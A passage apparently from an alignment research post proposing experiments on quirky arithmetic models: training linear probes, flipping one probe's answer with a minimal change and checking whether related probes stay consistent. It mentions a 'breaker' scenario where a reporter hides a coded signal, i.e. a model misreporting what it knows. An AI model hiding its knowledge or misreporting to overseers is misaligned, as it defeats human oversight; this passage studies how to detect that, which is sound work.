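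These experiments measure whether the model's behaviour changes, not whether the reporter's other answers remain plausible. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test. The quirky models would suit a first attempt, since correct answers are available for every question. An experimenter could train probes for several related facts about the same sum, make the smallest change that flips one probe's answer, rerun the later layers and check whether the other probes' answers still fit the arithmetic. A linear probe is too simple to hide the kind of coded signal the breaker describes, so a failure would more likely mean that the probe was detecting something the model doesn't use.
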